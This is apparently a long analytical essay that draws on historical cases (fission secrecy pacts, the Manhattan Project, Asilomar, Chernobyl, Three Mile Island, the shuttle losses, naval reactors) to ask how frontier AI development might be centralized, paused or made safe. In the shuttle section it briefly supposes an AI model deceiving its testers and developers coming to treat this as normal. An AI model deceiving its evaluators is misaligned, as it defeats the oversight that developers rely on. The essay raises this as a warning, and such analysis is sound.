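The OSRD shows that a democracy can set research priorities centrally without producing a Lysenko. Authoritarian governments can also rely on competing companies. South Korea's military governments of the 1960s to 1980s jailed opponents but relied on private companies that had to compete abroad, and Korean industry advanced quickly. China now has dozens of competing AI developers under one-party rule.

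Planning and dictatorship together made Lysenko's rise possible but not inevitable. East Germany had both, yet largely escaped his influence. The geneticist Hans Stubbe, who directed a major institute there, repeated experiments that supposedly supported Lysenko, failed to reproduce the results and published his findings. He had enough standing with the government to survive the dispute.

Dictatorship can prevent planners from getting the facts they need. The Soviet census of 1937 counted millions fewer people than Stalin had led the country to expect. The government suppressed the results and had several of the statisticians shot. A planner in a democracy may also dislike bad news, but the person who brings it can take it to newspapers, courts or opposition politicians instead.

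For a national AI project, this means that secrecy and the treatment of critics may matter more than central budgeting. An elected government could still resemble the Soviet one in this respect if it classified the research, became the field's only employer and revoked the security clearances of researchers who disagreed.

### Innovation and safety

Most of this research measures how much countries invented, not whom their technology harmed. Some supporters of a merged AI project hope that it would slow research down, but there is little support for this in the Soviet record. The Soviet Union developed weapons and rockets quickly, though it was slow with goods its planners considered unimportant. A government that nationalized AI would almost certainly treat it as a priority, but could easily neglect safety work.

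Drug regulation gives a more direct comparison. In 1957, a West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide under laws that did not require proof of safety before sale. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide whose mothers took it while pregnant. Companies also competed in the United States, but the law there required government approval. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence and never approved the drug. East Germany's expert committee also refused it.

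East Germany, a planned economy, and the United States, a market economy, thus avoided most of the harm from thalidomide because each had a central body that could refuse a new drug. The American body did this without owning any drug companies, which makes it an example of a common rule. But the East German government was much less careful with its own project. From the 1970s it secretly gave steroids to thousands of athletes, many of them children, and the experts who had refused thalidomide did not stop it. The Soviet state likewise both owned the Chernobyl reactor and was responsible for checking it.

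## Wartime secrecy and self-government among scientists

Polanyi trusted scientists to coordinate by publishing their results and choosing their own problems. Scientists have occasionally tried to use the same independence to hold back dangerous work. Physicists tried this with nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, before the US government took over the research and built the atomic bomb in one secret project. Biologists tried it with gene splicing in 1974.

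### The physicists' pact of 1939

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, or *fission*, and release energy. If it also releases more than one neutron, these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might be used to generate power or build a bomb. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep further results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought caution meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

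In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that American physicists might decide to withhold results, and that he would send a cable if they did. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay their papers if most of his colleagues wanted that.

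By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a workable plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, which left the French team as the main holdout.

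Joliot-Curie's team refused to join the secrecy pact. They thought a bomb was many years away but nuclear power was not, and they needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community were behind it, and Fermi had written to Paris in February without mentioning secrecy. A mistaken press report also led them to believe that an American group had already announced their discovery. In his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot-Curie accepted the principle of an agreement but insisted that it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work.

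In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the estimate and alerted their governments.

One group could defeat the pact because a single publication was enough to reveal the result. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the French were no more optimistic than some scientists who joined. Fermi and Niels Bohr also doubted that anyone could soon build a bomb, but unlike the French, they went along with their colleagues instead of trusting their own judgment.

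### Voluntary censorship in 1940

Fission researchers in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing when war began in September 1939, but Americans continued. When Szilard asked a government committee for help, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists, whose careers would suffer most if they could not publish.

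In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that pointed toward plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Research Council committee, then asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His group would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks this system covered American fission research, and the government had no part in running it.

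Germany was defeating France at the time, which made the danger much easier to believe. The plan also needed fewer people to agree, because most important American physics papers went through one journal's office and Breit could reach nearly every author through a few editors. Authors also lost less than under an outright ban, because they kept their claim to the discovery.

Weart thinks that withholding one result might have changed the war. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's group had found that carbon would work. German physicists wrongly concluded that it would not, and relied on scarce heavy water. Some later historians think this error mattered less, because German officials seem to have known that purer carbon might work but thought it too expensive. The British also neglected carbon, so American secrecy left an ally's mistake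 uncorrected too.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from this that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### Several routes to a bomb in one project

The US Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Nobody knew the best way to make bomb material, so Groves paid for several. Two plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, one with magnets and the other by pumping a gas through porous barriers. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The project also dropped methods that looked less promising. For example, it abandoned Princeton's isotron in early 1943, according to the National Park Service.

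Parallel work saved the plutonium bomb. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, found that plutonium would go off too early in their preferred design. They switched to implosion, which a small group had studied since 1943 despite widespread doubts.

However, the project had overlooked one useful method. Philip Abelson, who had co-written the Berkeley paper, was separating uranium by heat for the Navy, which the Army's project had largely shut out. In 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, heard about Abelson's progress and persuaded Groves to build a third plant, which supplied slightly enriched uranium to the other two. A central project can fund several methods at once, but in this case one of them came from outside it.

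### What the workers at Oak Ridge did not know

Groves relied on compartmentalization. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Edward Condon, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, resigned over the policy in April 1943. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, he told Oppenheimer that it was like doing the job "with three hands tied behind your back."

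Oppenheimer won a partial exception to the secrecy rules for Los Alamos, where scientists discussed the whole problem at a weekly colloquium. After Groves complained, he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

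The policy nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant because its staff kept measuring their uranium wrongly. The Army at first opposed even this visit. Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and believed the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at causing fission. A small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb, if dissolved in water, could therefore start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

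Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities of uranium, and Richard Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the danger worse than Segrè had reported, partly because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

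Feynman told this story decades later to entertain an audience, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers calculate how to store material safely. The story is good evidence about two of the steps in error correction. Compartmentalization kept the people nearest the danger from noticing it, and central authority let the project fix it quickly once someone noticed.

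Feynman also ran a group of young technicians who did calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months. Feynman credits the explanation for the speedup, but the group had also gained a new supervisor and begun running several problems at once.

Secrecy did not stop leaks, either. The project opened more than 1,500 investigations into disclosures of classified information (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014). Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy at Los Alamos, was a physicist with wide access, and he benefited from the same openness that helped the laboratory's other scientists.

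### Dangers the physicists understood

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked Teller's calculation, found unjustified assumptions and judged the danger extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that the fire would lose energy faster than it produced it, but they recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

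Bethe seriously checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he was right that it would not. But everyone who reviewed the question belonged to the project, and people outside it did not know the question had been raised. Physicists trained in the same methods later misjudged how lithium-7 would react in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, so agreement among them was not proof.

Two scientists at Los Alamos also died in experiments to measure how close a plutonium core was to starting a chain reaction. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a heavy brick onto a core and set off a burst of radiation. The laboratory tightened its rules and began to discuss remote controls. Nine months later Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to keep apart two halves of a metal shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

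Unlike the workers at Oak Ridge, Daghlian and Slotin knew what could happen. Colleagues had warned Slotin about his method, and he was demonstrating it to others when he slipped. The laboratory noticed the problem after the first death but did not end hands-on experiments of this kind until after the second. By then the war was over, and the laboratory had much less reason to hurry.

### Racing a rival that had stopped

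Belfield, who favors an allied AI project, has also warned against starting a project because of a race that doesn't exist. President Roosevelt approved the atomic program in October 1941, when many of its scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany decided against a crash program in June 1942, mainly because a bomb would arrive too late to affect the war and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Belfield argues that the American effort mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade.

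The New York Review of Books similarly claims that the United States would not have built the bomb if it had heeded military intelligence. That goes too far, because no spy could have reported the German decision before Germany made it. Good intelligence could at most have led the United States to reconsider from mid-1942 onward.

Stronger evidence came in November 1944, when an American mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign because the German threat had gone, and he agreed not to tell colleagues his reasons. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 others signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan, but it never reached President Truman.

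Supporters of centralization point out that one order can stop a single project. But the people who could have given that order in this case had found another reason to continue, the war with Japan. Secrecy also kept Rotblat's argument from spreading among colleagues who might have agreed with him.

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had disagreed with the earlier estimates, but few people had clearance to see the dispute. Belfield guesses that this imaginary "missile gap" brought the buildup forward by around five years.

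Governments have also underestimated rivals, as Belfield acknowledges. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. AI companies have real competitors, whose products they can buy and test. They are more likely to be wrong about what they cannot see, such as unreleased models or whether China's government is planning a crash program. A national project justified by such a program would need a way to check that the program existed and to let skeptics challenge the evidence.

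### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, phoned him to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the warning at first, then consulted colleagues and abandoned the experiment.

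In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would add genes from animal viruses. Time's *DOOMSDAY* called the request the first such self-policing since physicists attempted it in 1939. The pause lasted until February 1975, when 134 scientists, by Time's count, met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the work could resume under strict safety rules.

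*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) states that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. However, Berg and Singer helped organize Asilomar, and nobody inspected laboratories for compliance, so we can be more confident that no breach became public than that none happened.

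The pause restricted scientists fairly little, since it covered only some experiments and they knew that a conference would soon reconsider it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the leading method of cloning genes, signed the letter. The European Molecular Biology Organization offered to help with the conference, and Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, credit the organization with an important role in guidelines on both continents. Scientists also had a selfish reason to cooperate. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that they feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field.

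The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer reported millions of experiments and no documented harm to public health. That record suggests that the early guidelines were too cautious and that the NIH corrected them, which never happens with many regulations. It also means the moratorium probably prevented little harm, because the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared.

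Commercial pressure was already growing. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Berg worried that news of the patent would disrupt the safety discussions.

In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Its members discovered the breach in February but kept working with the material for about a month before destroying it. The university investigated only after rumors spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

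Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the strictest NIH rules by making an artificial insulin gene, and won the race to produce human insulin. The rules covered natural genes because other DNA might come with them, so the artificial gene was also safer. But the guidelines did not bind privately funded research, so Stanford suggested requiring companies that licensed its patent to follow them.

### Who was in the room at Asilomar

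The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. Nobody attended from Science for the People, an activist group that wanted the public to share in decisions about research. The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning engineered microbes for military use, but the organizers left this out of the statement they put to the meeting.

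Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately kept the agenda narrow because time was short and many of the feared applications were still speculative. That is a reasonable defense for leaving out human genetic engineering, but a weaker one for leaving out weapons because, as Cobb notes, the Soviet Union had already begun a secret program to develop them with recombinant DNA.

A broader guest list at Asilomar probably would not have stopped that program. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty among governments, took effect a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union signed it and cheated, partly because it wrongly believed the United States was cheating too. The treaty had no inspectors who could have corrected that belief.

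### Conditions for holding back

The cases differ in who had to cooperate, how easily others could detect a breach, and what people stood to gain from one.

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Detecting a breach | Commercial stakes | State backing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Easy, since the breach was a publication | Hopes of nuclear power | None | Failed within weeks |
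| Fission censorship, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Easy, for the same reason | Small | None at first | Held |
| Manhattan Project secrecy | Staff of one project | Hard when the leaker was a spy | Small | Complete | Failed against Soviet spies |
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Laboratories in many countries | Moderate, through papers and gossip | Growing | Informal | No known breach |
| A pause in frontier AI | A few leading companies, plus close followers | Hard for work inside a company | Enormous | Voluntary commitments in the US | Untested |

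These famous cases cannot show how often voluntary restraint works, because a pact that nobody joined, or one that a laboratory broke in secret, would leave little trace. Several conditions also changed together between 1939 and 1940, so nobody can say how much of the difference in outcome was due to the war and how much to Breit's better plan. The 1939 attempt came so close to succeeding that a letter from Fermi might have changed the result.

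Frontier AI has a small number of leaders who know each other, which was the most encouraging condition in 1939. It also has the weakness that Joliot-Curie identified, because an agreement among the American leaders would leave out Chinese developers who are only months behind. The commercial stakes are far higher than in any of these cases. Breit could compensate physicists by preserving their claim to a discovery, but a company that gave up months of sales would want much more than that.

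The biggest difference may be how easily violations can be detected. Physicists and biologists wanted to publish their work, so anyone who broke a pact would probably have revealed it. An AI company can profit from a more capable model by secretly using it for its own research. Outsiders can see large data centers, but they can't tell whether the chips inside are running safety tests or training the next model. A pause would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment, which neither the physicists nor the biologists had.

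## Accident records in nuclear power and spaceflight

Before the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, engineers had found and written about the main danger, but the operators on duty did not know of their findings. The Soviet state owned and regulated all its reactors, while dozens of American companies ran reactors under a separate government regulator. Both systems failed at the second step of error correction, which is getting a finding to someone who can act on it.

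### What the designers knew before Chernobyl

Operators control a reactor by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of its core. In the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, most rods had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 meters of water filled the channel beneath the graphite, and when the rod came down again, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so lowering the rods for an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

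The first serious warning about the RBMK reactor came from Leningrad in November 1975, when operators hurried to restart a reactor with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. A fuel channel burst and radioactive material escaped. The ministry that built nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, but a different ministry was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), which relies mostly on memoirs, reports that the weapons ministry conducted its own investigation and refused to show the other ministry its findings. A trainee from Chernobyl visited the control room the day after the accident but could not read the log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share it with the other ministry's employees.

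After the Leningrad accident, a new rule required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. He said they had not been told that with too few rods in place, the emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and had reason to blame the designers, but an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also concluded, in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), that the operators did not understand why the rule mattered for safety.

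In late 1983, physicists measured the rod effect while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. He never imposed the limit, and the IAEA group concluded that people apparently forgot about it. Many had assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

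The Chernobyl accident occurred on April 26, 1986, during a test of the plant's electrical supply. According to a later calculation, the operators had left the equivalent of only eight control rods in the core. The plant computer that calculated this figure took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 meters from the control desk. Three seconds after the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, alarms showed the power rising out of control. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group thought the rods were probably decisive, though it could not be certain. It also criticized the operators for changing the test while it was under way.

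The Soviet authorities announced the main repairs within six weeks of the accident. Engineers had already proposed many of these changes, so the authorities could have ordered them years earlier. A single owner could fix every reactor at once, but it also wanted electricity, and no regulator was strong enough to resist it.

The Soviet government at first blamed the operators, and the IAEA's advisers accepted this. Some Western analysts then found that the official account could not explain how fast the power had risen, so they looked for another cause and found the rods. In the Soviet Union, the engineer Nikolai Steinberg led a new investigation for the nuclear regulator. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the design institutes refused to hand over their data. He found it in the evidence from the criminal case, which a senior judge let him use. The correction therefore depended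 on people the designers did not control.

### Four warnings before Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. High pressure keeps the water in this type of reactor liquid. When a valve sticks open, the pressure drops, water can boil in the core, and steam can push water up into the tank whose gauge the operators watch. The gauge then shows plenty of water while the reactor is losing it. The operators at Davis-Besse misread the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage.

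Several people saw what could happen at full power. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes the memos that circulated at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | A colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing |
| January 1978 | An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The NRC did not tell the power companies |
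| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, who led emergency cooling work at Babcock & Wilcox | The company did not send out new instructions |
| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and told no other customers |

On March 28, 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators relied on the same kind of misleading gauge and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the fuel melted. A presidential commission later concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the cooling on.

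The separate organizations provided independent checks, since people at the manufacturer, the regulator and another power company all spotted the problem. But none of them was clearly responsible for telling every plant about it. The engineers at Babcock & Wilcox who understood the danger were in a different department from those who wrote instructions for customers. The NRC collected reports from plants but had no systematic way to look for patterns in them. It could also label a problem "generic", meaning it affected many plants, and then license a new plant without solving the problem.

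A warning might also have been lost at Three Mile Island. The people who sorted reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong elsewhere.

The Soviet ministry deliberately withheld its findings, while the Americans mostly failed to follow up on theirs. The American problem was easier to fix because a new organization could take on the follow-up. The much greater harm at Chernobyl is a poor measure of which system handled warnings better, because Chernobyl lacked the kind of strong containment building that kept in nearly all the dangerous radioactive material at Three Mile Island.

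### How American power companies inspect each other

In December 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant watching people work. INPO rates the plant and reports privately to its owner. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO also holds a closed session each year where the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst.

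INPO also took on a job that nobody had done in 1978, which was to share the lessons of one plant's incidents with the others. Plants report incidents to INPO, and its analysts pick out those that could happen elsewhere and send recommendations to every plant. The next inspection team checks whether the plant has followed them.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why competing managers accepted this. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant, so each company's future depended on the worst performer. Devanney puts more weight on a federal law that makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, and adds that insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO. Rees's explanation seems stronger for 1979, when an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor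 for each accident, while the accident at Three Mile Island cost its owner at least $1 billion.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh letter, and the chief executive soon left. Rees therefore considers the NRC's legal power part of the reason self-regulation worked.

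Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules and the plants gained experience, so nobody can say how much. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel liner less than a centimeter thick to hold back the high-pressure water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it, and the NRC had let the plant postpone the inspection that would have found it sooner.

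In 1979 most of the power companies were regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant. AI companies, by contrast, may be helping a direct competitor when they share incident reports.

### Selling reactors to companies that compete

From the late 1990s, about half of US reactors passed from regulated utilities, whose prices the state controlled, to companies that competed to sell electricity on the open market. Critics feared that the new owners would save money on safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. This comparison removes the effect of anything that made all reactors safer, such as a new NRC rule.

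The study measured fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned events that could lead to an accident. Hausman found no evidence that safety got worse, and some measures improved. A likely reason is that safety problems often lead to shutdowns, and a company that sells at market prices loses money every day its reactor is off. A regulated utility could often pass much of that cost on to its customers.

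The sales also concentrated ownership. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that three companies came to control more than a third of US nuclear capacity, and that deregulation and consolidation together were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance. A company with many reactors can move experienced managers to a poorly performing plant and use the same procedures at every site. Having fewer owners might therefore partly explain Hausman's results, even though those owners now faced more competition.

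Fires and unplanned shutdowns happen often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. An owner loses money from every shutdown, but the law caps what the owner would pay after a disaster, so the financial incentive to prevent accidents may not extend to catastrophes.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA ran the space shuttle as one program with many contractors. It lost *Challenger* in January 1986 and *Columbia* in February 2003, and each accident killed all seven people aboard. Engineers had known for years about the fault that caused each accident.

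*Challenger*'s booster rockets were built in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Hot gas had damaged O-rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument.

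The engineers' case against launching Challenger in the cold looked weaker than it was because they had focused on the flights with O-ring damage. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, also included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

Richard Feynman, who had explained the uranium danger at Oak Ridge, served on the commission. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then would be 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

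In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA gradually came to accept damage to the O-rings, and rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. The engineers had originally expected no damage. When they found some, they studied it, saw that the joint had still held, and officially accepted the risk. Slightly worse damage on a later flight then looked like a small step beyond what they had already approved. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. It requires no rule-breaking, because people follow the procedures each time and judge new risks against those they have already accepted.

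The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up because insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The design rules did not allow foam to come off, but a later review found that it had done so on at least 65 earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. NASA had created a new safety office after *Challenger*, but the board that investigated *Columbia* found that safety staff still depended on the programs they were supposed to check.

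AI developers could drift in the same way. If a model deceives its testers once and nothing bad happens, the developers may treat a similar result in the next model as normal. A company with rivals might correct this if an outsider who wasn't used to such results saw them. But rivals that find the same behavior in their own models may get used to it too.

### The US Navy's reactors

The *Columbia* board compared NASA with the US Navy's reactor program, which is at least as centralized. One office controls the design, maintenance and operating standards of all naval reactors and approves the training of their operators. The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, where one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year.

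Admiral Hyman Rickover built the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and led it for over 30 years. His successors serve eight-year terms and answer to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so a fleet commander who wants a ship at sea cannot order them to lower their standards. The program's representatives at shipyards report directly to headquarters. The *Columbia* board also praised the program for seeking out bad news. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers have to look for objections. By 2003 the program had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of *Challenger*.

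Centralization alone cannot explain this record, because the Soviet Navy was also centralized and had several serious reactor accidents. In 1961 a coolant leak on the submarine *K-19* exposed its crew to radiation that killed eight men within weeks. In 1985 a submarine's reactor exploded during refueling near Vladivostok, killing ten people.

The American record is also less conclusive than it looks. American commercial reactors have had one major meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one in four chance of completing 7,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The Navy's reactors are also much smaller than commercial ones, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check for near misses. Counting only reactor accidents leaves out losses such as the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that its reactor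 had probably shut down when the crew most needed power to reach the surface.

### Are such accidents unavoidable?

Three Mile Island led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that some technologies will have disasters however well people manage them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow thought unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while fast-spreading trouble requires central control and drilled responses. Since no organization could fully provide both, he wanted to abandon nuclear power.

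A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organizations do manage both. On the Navy aircraft carriers they studied, officers gave orders through a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing. The group called these *high-reliability organizations* and credited their safety to constant training, backup systems and leaders who put safety first.

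Davis-Besse is a problem for Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. The failures at Three Mile Island may have been hard to foresee the first time, but engineers had explained a very similar sequence at Davis-Besse more than a year earlier. NASA also knew about the problems with the O-rings and the foam before the shuttle accidents, and Perrow did not count *Challenger* as the kind of accident his theory predicts. In these cases, the Berkeley group was right that an organization that learned from its incidents could have avoided disaster.

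In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan explains why organizations often fail to learn. He examined the US military's control of nuclear weapons, which seemed to have an excellent record, and found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida because somebody was running a training tape as a satellite came into view. People had reasons to hide such incidents or describe them as successes, so the military learned less from them than it should have. This is a good reason for caution about the naval reactor program's record.

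Sagan also warns that backups can make people careless, because everyone expects somebody else to catch mistakes. Each shuttle joint had a second O-ring, and many engineers kept relying on it after NASA stopped officially counting it as a backup in 1982. An AI project with several layers of review could have the same problem, even if its reviewers start out with different views.

Perrow's argument may apply better to frontier AI than to reactors. Engineers could explain why the graphite in the control rods was dangerous, but AI researchers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. Studying incidents will help less if nobody can tell which ones matter.

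### What separates the good records from the bad

| Program | Organizations in charge | Who could stop unsafe work | Lessons from earlier incidents | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet power reactors, to 1986 | One state, several ministries | A regulator too weak to resist demands for power | Often secret or unexplained | Chernobyl |
| US power reactors, to 1979 | Dozens of companies | The NRC, which was preoccupied with licensing | Seldom reached operators | Three Mile Island |
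| US power reactors, since 1979 | Many companies, with fewer owners over time | The NRC, with pressure from INPO | Sent to every plant and checked | No meltdown, but a close call in 2002 |
| Space shuttle | One agency and its contractors | Managers who also had to meet the schedule | Studied, then accepted as normal | Two losses in 135 flights |
| US naval reactors | One office | The same office, separate from fleet command | Taught throughout the program | No reported reactor accident |

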